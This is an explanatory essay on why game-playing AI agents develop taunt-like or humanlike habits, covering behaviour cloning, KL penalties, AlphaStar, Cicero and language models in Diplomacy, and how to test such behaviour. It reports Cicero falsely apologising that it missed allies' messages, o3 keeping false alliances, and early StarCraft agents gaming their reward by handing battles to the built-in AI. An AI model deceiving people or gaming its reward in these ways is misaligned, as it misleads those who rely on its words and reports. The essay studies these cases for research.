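An agent that learns only from wins and losses needs a huge number of games to find out whether taunting helps. With recordings of human players, an agent can learn to taunt from far fewer games by copying them. It can learn a taunt that helps no one win, as long as the taunt appears in the recordings often enough for the agent to learn when people use it.

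### Cloning and the KL penalty

Many developers train game agents in two stages, starting with behaviour cloning. In this stage, a network learns from recorded games to predict what a human player did next in each situation. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, so a perfect clone would make each gesture as often as the recorded players did.

A network trained to imitate human players copies their fidgeting but not their reasons for it. A player may fidget because the match is dull or a friend is watching, but the network usually observes only the state of the game. It learns that people sometimes fidget in such situations, and it does the same.

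The second stage is reinforcement learning, usually by self-play, starting from the clone. To stop the agent from forgetting how people play, developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's policy moves away from the clone's. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020) traces the use of a cloned policy as a guide back to AlphaGo.

For a single decision, it is possible to work out exactly what the penalty does. Let τ(a) be the probability that the clone gives action a, Q(a) the return the agent can expect after it, and β the strength of the penalty. The agent then maximises

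Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is 0 when they are identical. At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that the value of adding a little probability, Q(a) − β ln[π(a) / τ(a)] − β, must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

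π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Diplodocus chose its *Diplomacy* orders by a rule of the same form.

If all actions have the same value, the exponential factors cancel and the agent chooses each action as often as people do. If people make a gesture 5% of the time and it lowers the expected return by 0.01 compared with any alternative, then with β = 0.1 its weight is 0.05 × e^−0.1 = 0.0452, and the alternatives have a total weight of 0.95. The agent therefore makes the gesture with probability 0.0452 / 0.9952, or about 4.5% of the time. The table shows how this frequency changes with the strength of the penalty and the amount by which the gesture lowers the expected return.

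| Loss of return from the gesture | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |

The penalty preserves habits that reduce return only slightly, because dropping them improves return so little. With β = 0.1, an agent that stopped making the gesture entirely would gain 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 in return but incur a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/0.95), about 0.005.

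Developers can also swap π and τ in the penalty. The same gesture then occurs about 4.6% of the time, so the choice hardly matters for mild habits, but it does for harmful ones. With β = 0.1, a gesture that loses the agent a full point practically disappears under the first version but still occurs about 0.5% of the time under the second. This is because the second penalty becomes infinite if the agent never does something that people do.

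In a whole game, Q(a) must also include the penalties on later decisions, but the formula has the same form. It describes the policy that training reaches if it runs to completion. When β is very small, the pull towards human habits is so weak that noise in training can easily outweigh it, even for a harmless gesture.

Developers put up with copied habits because human data helps so much. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar plays *StarCraft II*, in which each player builds a base and commands an army in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports ratings of playing strength for versions of the agent in a simplified test. The rating was 149 without human data, 1,020 when reinforcement learning started from a clone, and 1,400 when the KL penalty was also added.

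### Hand warmers in *Melee*

The clearest case of a copied display comes from *Project Nabla* (2022), which built agents for *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. The project used nearly 100,000 tournament recordings. The developer trained each agent to imitate the players' actions in the recordings that included its character, about 20,000 for popular characters. This took a few days on one consumer graphics card.

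The cloned agents learned several difficult techniques. The developer was amused that they also learned "hand warmers", flashy displays of skill that players perform during a match to keep their hands warm. That purpose does not apply to the agents, and cloning did not reward them for any behaviour.

The developer had removed "handwarmers" from the data. The same filter removed doubles games and matches shorter than 30 seconds, so it probably worked on whole recordings and discarded warm-up matches. It would have kept any flourishes made during a real match.

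In the second stage, the agents played against themselves. They gained 0.01 points for each percentage point of damage they dealt and 1 point for each life they took, and lost the same amounts for damage they suffered and lives they lost. A KL penalty kept their behaviour close to the clone's, and the developer found that the penalty's weight mattered a great deal. Playing the character Falco, the clone took the first life in fewer than 30% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent. After reinforcement learning, the agent did so in more than 80%.

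This reward has no term for displays, but its formula suggests what should happen to them. A flourish that raises the chance of losing a life by one percentage point lowers the return by about 0.01, as in the middle row of the table, while one performed when the opponent is out of reach may not lower it at all. Hand warmers could therefore survive the second stage in safe moments and become rare in dangerous ones. However, the developer reported them only for the clones, and there is no record of whether the finished agents still made them.

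The agents did keep another human trait, slow reactions, for a time. They saw the game with a delay of only two frames, whereas a person takes around 18 to react, but after a little reinforcement learning they often still played as if they had human reflexes. With more training, they increasingly exploited their speed. The reward discourages slow reactions because they lose fights, so a harmless display should last longer.

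Phillip, an earlier bot for the same game, learned by reinforcement learning alone. Its successor starts by imitating recordings of human play, which vladfi1 writes in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)* makes it play "a lot more like a human". This supports the idea that the humanlike style comes from cloning, but the remark is a general impression and does not mention display behaviour.

The developer describes hand warmers as a way to keep the player's hands ready, so they are not taunts in the strict sense. Opponents can see them, though, and they would probably count as showing off in the survey of human players by Temsiririrkkul and colleagues. The clones could just as well have copied a real taunt, because cloning works the same way for both.

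### When the reward also favours flashy play

*Ripple* describes a bot trained by the same recipe for *Rocket League*, a kind of football played with cars. Recordings of the game do not include the players' inputs, so the developer trained a separate model to infer them from the movement of the cars and ball, and applied it to about 37,000 hours of play by professionals and top-ranked players. Ripple first learned to imitate these inferred actions. It then played against itself and its earlier versions, with a KL penalty for diverging from the policy it had learned by imitation.

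Unlike the *Melee* agents, Ripple received rewards for some spectacular moves. It earned points for touching the ball high in the air, and other rules encouraged advanced tricks such as air dribbles, in which a flying car carries the ball forward. The developer also favoured starting positions from which the players and the ball could stay in the air for a long time. Ripple may have copied its aerial moves from people, but the rewards or the extra practice could explain them equally well. Ripple was also rewarded for destroying an opponent's car, so this behaviour is not evidence that it copied malice from people.

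The project reports no unrewarded display comparable to hand warmers. Ripple could not have produced some human taunts, because its controls covered driving, jumping and flying but not the game's chat. The model also could not have inferred inputs that did not affect a car's movement.

The developer reduced the weight of the KL penalty during training. This is like moving from left to right in the table, where a habit that loses 0.01 points falls from 4.5% to almost nothing. In a later version, the weight rose and fell periodically. A mildly harmful habit could then fade while the penalty was weak and return when it strengthened, because the penalty always pulls the agent towards the original clone.

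### Did AlphaStar copy nervous clicking?

*StarCraft* players often click far more than they need to, for example by repeating the same order. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. After DeepMind announced the results, viewers complained that the agent had controlled its units with superhuman speed.

Boing Boing reported the view of a critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, that AlphaStar had copied "spam clicking" from human recordings and could not unlearn it. He argued that these useless clicks counted towards any limit on the number of actions, so DeepMind had to set a high limit, and that AlphaStar used this allowance for bursts of precise commands that no person could match.

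Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's AlphaStar project, confirmed soon after its announcement that the agents had learned the clicking by imitation and often repeated commands, such as orders to move. The agents could take up to 600 actions per minute over five seconds and 300 over a full minute. DeepMind had based these limits on human statistics, which include people's useless clicks. An agent that wasted fewer clicks than people do could therefore issue a greater number of useful commands within the same limits.

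The claim that the agent could not unlearn the habit is much less certain. Other commenters objected that DeepMind could simply have removed redundant clicks from the recordings or added a tiny penalty for each click. They also pointed out that a useless click gives no advantage, so if AlphaStar's bursts consisted of useless clicks, the matches were fairer than they appear from the raw numbers.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what the players' clicks did. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, perhaps to warm up his fingers, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle. Over the five games, Korzekwa found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than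 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat, with perfect accuracy and "no spam clicking".

AlphaStar apparently either copied the habit selectively or lost it where it did harm. The KL formula predicts this difference between quiet moments and battles. AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Idle clicks in a quiet moment have almost no effect on that reward, so they can remain as frequent as in human play. In a battle, a wasted action may lose units and eventually the game, so training should tend to remove it.

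DeepMind later imposed tighter limits and tested a new version of AlphaStar in online games. The table gives the average actions per minute for each of the three playable races. Vinyals and colleagues report both the total and the number the game counted as effective. The redundant share is the difference between the two as a percentage of the total.

| Race | AlphaStar: total | AlphaStar: effective | AlphaStar: redundant share | Humans: total | Humans: effective | Humans: redundant share |
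|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 183 | 9% | 260 | 174 | 33% |
| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 9% | 234 | 165 | 29% |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 19% | 317 | 205 | 35% |

The later version therefore wasted a much smaller share of its actions than its human opponents did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AlphaStar could select any set of units and give them an order in one action, while a person may need several clicks. The figures also cover only the final agent, not the clone, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning removed redundant clicks or cloning never fully reproduced them.

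The new limit was 22 actions in five seconds, not counting duplicates. In the simplified test, halving it lowered the agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, so this version did not depend on a high limit. However, the test cannot show whether DeepMind had to set a high limit in 2018 because of repeated clicks, since these no longer counted towards the limit.

Opponents do not normally see redundant clicking, so it is not a taunt, whatever its origin. It is useful here because it is a nervous habit that people show often, and DeepMind counted it.

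### Cicero's missed messages

Agents can also copy what human players say. Cicero, for example, often apologised to *Diplomacy* allies after leaving their messages unanswered. Markus Zijlstra's account in Dharna and colleagues suggests that the unanswered messages and the apologies had separate causes.

Cicero's developers designed it to send messages that matched its plans. Each turn, it generated several possible messages, and a filter rejected those that would put it at a disadvantage. If Cicero was about to do something an ally would resent, any honest message about it would hurt Cicero's position, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing.

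After leaving a message unanswered, Cicero often began the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes that it did so because people in the training data often wrote this after a silence. The excuse might well be true coming from a person, but it was false coming from Cicero. The requirement that Cicero be honest about its plans did not rule out the excuse, because the excuse concerned the previous turn.

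On this account, Cicero could produce the lie by continuing the conversation the way people do, without working out that it would calm its ally. The filter may also have let the excuse through because it was useful. In terms of the formula, human text supplied τ and the filter favoured messages with a high Q. Zijlstra's explanation remains a guess, since nobody has published a test in which Cicero learned from data without such apologies.

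### Threats and boasts from language models

A large language model has copied a great deal of human behaviour before it plays any game, because it has learned to predict text that includes war stories, sports interviews and arguments on internet forums. It can therefore produce a taunt without ever having been rewarded for one.

A vivid example comes from *AI Diplomacy*, a contest that the online publication Every launched in June 2025. Eighteen language models took part, with seven in each game. In every negotiation phase, a model could send up to five messages, each to one player or to all of them. One game opened with a message from DeepSeek's R1: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Every describes the threat as unprompted.

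R1's threat is close to a taunt, since it sounds like a boast, another player could read it, and it moved no units. But it may also have been an ordinary negotiating move, meant to frighten a rival into retreating or changing plans. "Unprompted" can only mean that nobody asked R1 to be aggressive, because the contest cast it as one of the great powers in a war, a role that encourages this kind of language.

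R1's threats in *Diplomacy* most likely came from the text it was trained on and were brought out by the setting. Reinforcement learning on the game is an unlikely source. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes the kind of software such contests need, which lets ordinary language models play without specialised training. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to improve R1's reasoning, which is different from rewarding it for threats that won games.

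Every found that other models behaved differently under the same rules. Anthropic's Claude models kept preferring peace, even when it meant certain defeat, while OpenAI's o3 maintained false alliances for dozens of turns. The game alone therefore did not determine the tone, and differences in how the companies trained their models probably contributed. Instructions can also matter, as they did in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Every picked R1's threat as a highlight from dozens of games, some of which lasted 36 hours, so it is impossible to say how typical the threat was.

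Many game experiments give models no way to taunt an opponent. In *PokerSkill* (2026), GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus each played at least 5,000 hands of poker against a poker program. *PokerSkill* required every response to follow a fixed data format, which prevented table talk, and the program would not have understood an insult anyway. The lack of taunts in such a test does not show whether the models would taunt human opponents.

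In games such as Werewolf, taunts are hard to tell apart from strategy. Some players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Because the game is mostly conversation, a hostile remark may be an attempt to discredit a rival. It would count as a taunt only if it did nothing to help the speaker's case.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the text, and what it removes

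Separating the two sources requires comparing the same model before and after training. In El and Zou's experiments on competition for approval, rejection fine-tuning added only 3.3 percentage points to Qwen's rate of populist campaign statements, which was already about 27%. Most of the populism therefore came from earlier training and the instructions. There is no similar measurement for taunts.

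Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play, which is closer to how other game agents learn. The models played noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. Their only reward was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training did not use a KL penalty, which would have discouraged the models from departing from their original way of writing.

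In each turn, a model wrote out its reasoning and then an action, and the program used only the action to update the game. A taunt in the reasoning therefore could not unsettle the opponent. Training could still have made taunts more common, because the policy gradient reinforced every word of a winning response, including words that had no effect on the game.

How training changed the players' words depended on the average with which the algorithm compared each reward. Some positions in a game have an advantage, such as the first player's in noughts and crosses. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, so its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. If the algorithm compares both with a common average of 0, it tends to reward whatever the first player writes and punish whatever the second player writes. These effects cancel out on average, but they make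 training noisy. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate average for each position in each game.

Without separate averages, the responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until a model might write only the command to bet and any boasting would have disappeared. The responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters when separate averages were used.

When the models stopped writing out their reasoning, their score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%, so the lost text had been useful. Unstable training can therefore remove useful text, so if a model stops taunting during self-play, that does not prove the taunts were useless.

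Liu and colleagues also used another language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games. Late in training, 78% of the reasoning included expected-value calculations, such as comparing the likely losses from calling a bet and from folding. The researchers did not classify its tone, so the study cannot show whether self-play made the models more boastful or less.

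## Testing which mechanism is at work

Suppose an agent in a team shooting game crouches repeatedly over opponents it has killed. Its opponents are copies of itself, and killed players see the scene for two seconds before they return. This looks like teabagging, but any of the mechanisms in the earlier sections could have produced it. To find out which one did, a researcher has to change something and see whether the crouching or the win rate changes.

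Before changing anything, it helps to count how often the agent crouches after a kill and how often it does so in similar moments without one. Rates of 40% and 4%, for example, would link the crouching to kills. If the two rates were equal, the agent would simply be crouching a lot, whether or not it had just made a kill.

The researcher should also check that the policy controls the character when it makes the gesture. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early *StarCraft II* agents whose rewards rose during training as hoped. Inspecting their behaviour showed that the agents had learned to leave the area where the policy controlled them, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle. If the shooting game's own code makes an idle character crouch, the agent's training does not explain the gesture.

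| Mechanism | What it predicts about the crouching | Experiment that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect usefulness | It raises the win rate even if opponents cannot see it | Disable it and compare win rates, with the gesture visible and hidden |
| Incidental reward | It depends on a side effect in the rules, or appears in some training runs and not in others | Remove the side effect; retrain from several random seeds |
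| Indifference between winning moves | It does not affect the win rate, and fades when delay lowers the return | Disable it; lower the discount factor or reward quick wins |
| Reward shaping | Its frequency follows the weight of an intermediate reward | Retrain with that weight at zero, half and double |
| Effect on the opponent | It raises the win rate only if opponents can see it | Hide the gesture from opponents |
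| Opponent modelling | The agent aims it at opponents that react | Give the agent and its opponents memory across games, and vary how opponents react |
| Copying from human players | It appears in the clone before reinforcement learning | Train without human data, or without the recordings that contain it |

Several mechanisms can be at work at once. For example, the agent may have copied the crouching from people and kept it because it did no harm. To separate the origin of the habit from what sustains it, a researcher can train the crouching out of a copy of the agent and then resume reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. If the crouching returns in most runs, something in the game probably favours it.

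### Disabling the crouch

The simplest experiment blocks the crouch action for five seconds after each kill. The result depends on what the agent does instead, so the researcher should compare win rates when the agent crouches, stands still for the same time, and moves on immediately. If the agent wins 50% of games when it crouches, 50% when it stands still and 51% when it moves on, then the pause lowers the win rate by one percentage point and crouching during it makes no difference.

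The win rate may fall after the block even if crouching is useless, because the block may put the agent in situations that it rarely met in training. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) similarly warns that neural-network agents that exchange messages may fail when a researcher cuts the messages off, even if they contained no useful information. It recommends training agents from scratch with and without the messages. The equivalent here is to train a second set of agents in a game where nobody can crouch near a body.

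### How many games a test needs

The number of games needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the win rate and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a one-point difference near a win rate of 50%, n = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 39,200, so the researcher needs about 39,000 games with the crouching and as many without it.

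| True difference in win rate | Games per condition |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |

These numbers are about twice the earlier estimates, such as 2,200 games for a three-point gain. A test of that smaller size would miss a real difference about half the time.

Small tests also provide weak evidence for indifference. With 1,000 games per condition, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so a researcher who finds no difference can't rule out that crouching adds or removes four points.

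Pairing the games can greatly reduce the number needed. The researcher saves the game just after a kill and continues it twice with the same random numbers, once with the crouching and once without. If only 10% of the pairs end with different winners, about 7,800 pairs (16,000 games) are enough to detect a one-point difference, compared with 78,000 games without pairing. This works only in a simulator, because a human opponent can't be returned to an earlier state.

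### Hiding the crouch

To test whether the crouching works through what the victim sees, the researcher edits the victim's observations so that the agent appears to stand while it crouches. Everything else stays the same, as in the blinding test with the runner that fell over when it saw a blocker lying down. If crouching raises the win rate by three points when it is visible and not at all when it is hidden, the victim's reaction explains the gain. If the gain is three points either way, crouching must help in some other way, perhaps by making the agent harder to hit.

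This test compares two differences, so it has four conditions and needs twice as many games in each as a test of one difference would. Detecting a one-point effect takes about 314,000 games.

The victim's reaction is much easier to measure than the win rate. If seeing the crouching raises the victim's chance of charging straight back at its killer from 20% to 50%, about 36 observations with crouching and 36 without are enough to detect the change. That would show that the victim reacts to the crouching, but not that its reaction helps the agent.

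To test whether the crouching is directed at the victim, the researcher can switch off the victim's view and let the agent observe this. If the agent then crouches after only 5% of kills instead of 40%, its behaviour depends on having an audience. Biologists used a similar comparison to study victory displays in crickets. The test is informative only if the agent's observations include whether the victim is watching, because otherwise the agent cannot respond to the change.

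### Changing the training

Suppose the developers gave the agent a small reward for making itself hard to hit, and crouching earns some of it. If this reward explains why the agent crouches after a kill, agents retrained with half the weight on it should do so less often, and agents retrained with double the weight should do so more often. The researcher has to retrain the agents from scratch, because a habit can outlast the reward that produced it. Changing the weight may also change how many kills an agent makes, so the right measure is the share of kills followed by crouching.

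Changing the discount factor gives a less clear answer, because lowering it should reduce crouching under either explanation. A 20-step crouch that delays the next reward lowers that reward's value by 2% when γ is 0.999 and by 18% when γ is 0.99, so an agent that crouches because delay hardly matters should crouch less with the lower factor. If the crouching instead provokes an opponent's mistake that leads to a reward 300 steps later, the lower factor cuts the present value of that reward from 74% to 5% of its full amount. Hiding the gesture from the opponent would distinguish the two explanations. So would a small bonus for quick wins, like the one that reduced Leela's wandering in won endgames, if it leaves the value of later mistakes almost unchanged.

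Retraining from several random seeds shows whether the habit depends on luck. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting parameters. If one of ten runs produces the crouching, the true share of such runs could plausibly be from 0.3% to 45%. If all ten do, the share is probably at least 69%, which suggests a common cause. The crouching still need not be useful, since all ten runs may share the same human recordings or the same bug. Playing more games with one agent cannot replace these runs, because 39,000 games measure that agent's behaviour precisely but reveal little about what another training run would produce.

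Training without human data can weaken an agent so much that the comparison becomes unfair, as it did with AlphaStar. Removing only the recordings of teabagging is a better test. Researchers can also measure how often the clone crouches after kills before reinforcement learning starts. If people crouched after 42% of kills and the clone does so after 40%, copying is enough to explain where the habit came from.

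To test opponent modelling, the researcher needs opponents that respond differently to taunts. One could charge whenever it sees the agent crouch, and another could ignore the crouching. The agent plays a series of games against each, remembers earlier games, and trains on the return from the whole series. The opponents also need memory if a taunt is to affect them in later games. An agent that models its opponents might crouch equally often at both in the first game, but by the fifth game crouch after 60% of its kills against the reactive opponent and 5% against the other. The researcher can then swap the agent's memories of the two opponents. If the agent now crouches more often at the opponent that ignores it, the agent is using what it learned about each opponent.

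### Signals that nobody uses

A gesture can look like communication even if it communicates nothing. Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling* from *positive listening*, which people often confuse. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message makes the receiver behave differently than an empty message would.

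One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, which calculates how much a message m reveals about the sender's next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · ln[ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum covers all combinations of actions and messages. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and rises as the message better predicts the action.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games. In each round, both agents saw a new, random table of rewards, exchanged messages, and then chose their actions at the same time. Sending a message carried no penalty. The agents' interests partly overlapped, so each could gain from knowing what the other would do. After training, their messages indicated their next actions. Speaker consistency, which measures this link, was about 0.20 in games with two actions, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

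The researchers then trained agents that each received a random symbol in place of the other's message, so no message could help either agent. The table gives speaker consistency for this and other versions of the experiment.

| Version | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols replace the messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
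| No training for the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages tracked the actions just as well when nobody received them, because both outputs use the same layers of the network. Those layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions, so the messages differ between those situations too, even if the message output's own parameters never change. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, most of the relationship disappeared.

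Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message in a fixed situation and recalculating the probabilities of the receiver's actions, a measure they call the causal influence of communication. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of test games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. The receivers did not need the messages because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the table of rewards.

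The crouching agent easily meets the condition for positive signalling, since it crouches ten times as often after a kill as at other times, but this is weak evidence of a taunt. To play well, the agent's network must distinguish having just killed an opponent from still being in a fight, and that distinction could affect the crouch output by accident. The crouch would also give the victim no new information about the kill.

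Testing for positive listening requires the hiding experiment, in which the researcher compares the victim's action probabilities in the same situation with the crouching visible and hidden. Averaging over all situations could miss the effect. If healthy victims charge and wounded teammates who also see the crouching retreat, the two reactions may cancel out.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and *Emergent Language* (2024) loosens it further by including messages that the receiver processes and then disregards. The stricter version is more useful here, because a taunt can help the agent win only if it changes the opponent's actions. But a reaction does not make the crouching a taunt, since a witness may shoot at a crouching player simply because it is an easier target.

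### Measuring influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar measure for ordinary actions as well as messages. It compares what the other agent does after an action with what it would do on average across the actions the first agent might have taken. For the crouching, it is

influence = Σ_b p(b | crouch) · ln[ p(b | crouch) / p(b) ]

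Here b is the victim's next action and p(b) is its average probability. Suppose the victim charges 50% of the time after a crouch and 20% otherwise, and the agent crouches after 40% of kills. The average chance of a charge is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the influence of the crouch is 0.069.

The measure does not show whether the influence helps. If the crouching instead frightened victims, and charges fell from 50% to 20%, its influence would be 0.076, almost the same. The researcher still has to test which reaction makes the agent more likely to win.

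Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence through messages was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. For the crouching agent, an average over a whole match could therefore hide a strong reaction in the few seconds after a kill. The comparison must start from the same victim memory as well as the same visible situation, because the victim may be reacting to something that happened earlier. A researcher can restore a program's memory but not a person's, so tests against people would need a model that predicts their reactions, and errors in the model would make the estimate less reliable.

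The experiments themselves are not evidence that unrewarded signals emerge, because Jaques and colleagues added influence to the reward:

reward = α × reward from the game + β × influence

In one game, agents gathered apples and cleaned a river. An agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view. The agent was rewarded for changing its neighbour's behaviour, so this signal was not spontaneous, even though it looks like it was. When the researchers added a message channel to the same game, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone (α = 0). Agents without the influence reward showed almost no sign of coordinating through messages. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also adds influence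 to the reward. For the crouching agent, a researcher should measure influence but not train on it.

### What observers add

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one *Dota 2* bot played the professional Dendi in front of an audience. Dendi pleaded with the bot to stop bullying him. Nextgov's *For the First Time, AI Crushed a Professional Dota 2 Player* reports that he kept saying "This guy is scary" as the bot wore down his health. He lost the first game in less than ten minutes and surrendered the second after a few minutes.

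Dendi may have been partly joking for the crowd, but his words are good evidence of how it felt to play the bot. They are weak evidence that the bot was taunting him, because wearing down an opponent's health is an ordinary way to win at *Dota 2*, and a much stronger player can seem like a bully just by playing well. Dendi also said that the bot felt a little like a human but "at the same time it's something else".

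People see social behaviour in things much simpler than reinforcement learning agents. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others saw living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman.

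Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to interpret the shapes as people. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", even when they thought the other two shapes had provoked it by teasing. Heider and Simmel suggest that they did so because the large triangle kept hitting the small one until the small one could no longer move. This group's answers are weaker evidence that people spontaneously interpret shapes as people, because the students were told to do so and one of the questions was "Why did the two triangles fight?" Heider and Simmel had also arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase.

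One scene in Heider and Simmel's film is especially similar to the crouching agent's behaviour. After the large triangle was shut in the house, the small triangle and the disc circled and touched each other. Eight of the 36 students said the two shapes were happy or elated, and three said the shapes kissed. Heider and Simmel thought the students saw the movement this way largely because of the events before it. For the same reason, an agent's repeated movement can look like gloating just after a kill but might look like a greeting before the fight.

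Agreement between observers therefore does not show why an agent acts, since nearly all the students agreed about the character of a piece of cardboard. If 35 of 36 people call the crouching agent a bully, this shows that the behaviour is taunt-like, but the researcher still has to do the experiments to find out why the agent crouches. It would be better to show people recordings with the kills cut out, or with crouches inserted at random moments, to find out which features make them see a taunt.

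### Whether to call it a taunt

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about how they name parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested using a name like "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes the routine understands. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the researcher Melanie Mitchell later listed this habit among common fallacies about AI.

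If the crouching agent's action list contains a button named "taunt", 400 presses will appear in the log as 400 taunts, whatever caused them. Researchers could instead record "action 12 within five seconds of a kill". A reader would then need evidence that action 12 is directed at the victim before calling it a taunt.

There is also a case for using the ordinary word "taunt", because the definition used here concerns an act and its audience and does not require the agent to feel contempt. Biologists describe victory displays in crabs without settling what a crab feels. A human victim may also find a program's crouching just as annoying as a person's.

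The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general defence of such language. He used the term *intentional stance* for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. A person playing against a chess computer can't predict its moves from its circuits, but can often predict them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, the success of such predictions justifies the description.

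On this view, the intentional description, "it wants to provoke its victim", has to predict more than the plain description, "it crouches after kills". The intentional description implies that the agent will stop crouching when nobody can see it, and crouch more at victims that react. If a researcher disables the crouch button, the agent might turn to another visible insult, such as shooting the body. If the agent behaves in these ways, there is some reason to use the intentional description. If it keeps crouching at victims that it can tell are not watching, the plain description predicts its behaviour better and assumes less.

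However, the intentional stance does not identify the mechanism. An agent could pass the audience test because it copied players who teabag only when someone is watching, or because training rewarded it for provoking mistakes. "Taunt-like" is the better word until a researcher has at least shown that the crouching depends on an audience. After that, "taunt" is reasonable if the act also meets the rest of the definition, but using the word does not imply that the agent has feelings.

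### How far to trust anecdotes

Most reports of strange behaviour in agents include none of these experiments. *AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, is more careful than most. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are newly documented and ten come from public sources such as papers, interviews and blog posts. The editors asked for first-hand accounts, contacted some researchers to clarify details, marked direct quotations and listed the source of each story. They also promised contributors that they could read the paper before publication. This helps catch factual errors but does not test a contributor's explanation.

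The editors did not try to collect a representative sample. In a call for stories shared through their networks and social media, they asked for cases where AI "surprised its creators, especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and said that AI can seem "mischievous or clever at times". They also approached researchers who had already told them a suitable story. This is a sensible way to find striking cases, but it leaves out the many agents that did nothing surprising.

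Anecdotes alone are not enough to tell whether taunting is a rare accident or a common tendency. Suppose researchers train 1,000 agents, and each has a 2% chance of picking up a useless crouch after kills. On average, 20 agents will do so. If the researchers report half of these cases and none of the other agents, a collection of anecdotes will contain about ten apparent taunters. It would contain about the same number if they had trained 100 agents, 20% of them crouched, and half of those cases were reported.

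Selection can also distort the description of a single agent's behaviour. Someone who watches hundreds of matches will remember the one in which the agent crouched five times over a rival. To avoid this, a researcher can use the first recordings to choose a gesture to study, then count it only in new matches.

Anecdotes are most convincing when other people can check the explanation against known rules. They can do this for Mikayel Samvelyan's story about the recovering shields in *StarCraft II* by looking up the game's rules and the reward. Markus Zijlstra's story about Diplodocus is harder to check, because the game record could confirm the support orders and the attack, but not that the support was meant as a signal.

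In another account from the collection, Michael Dennis and colleagues trained a program to disturb the movements of two simulated robots and rewarded it for widening the gap between their scores. The program appeared to recognise which robot was which, pushing one harder and making the task easier for the other. The reward directly encouraged this unequal treatment, which an onlooker might call bullying and favouritism. The researchers never fully worked out how the program told the robots apart.

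A report of a crouching agent would be much more useful if it came with a saved copy of the agent, its reward function and any human recordings used in training. Other people could then hide the crouch, disable it and retrain the agent. The report should also state how many other agents the researcher trained and watched.
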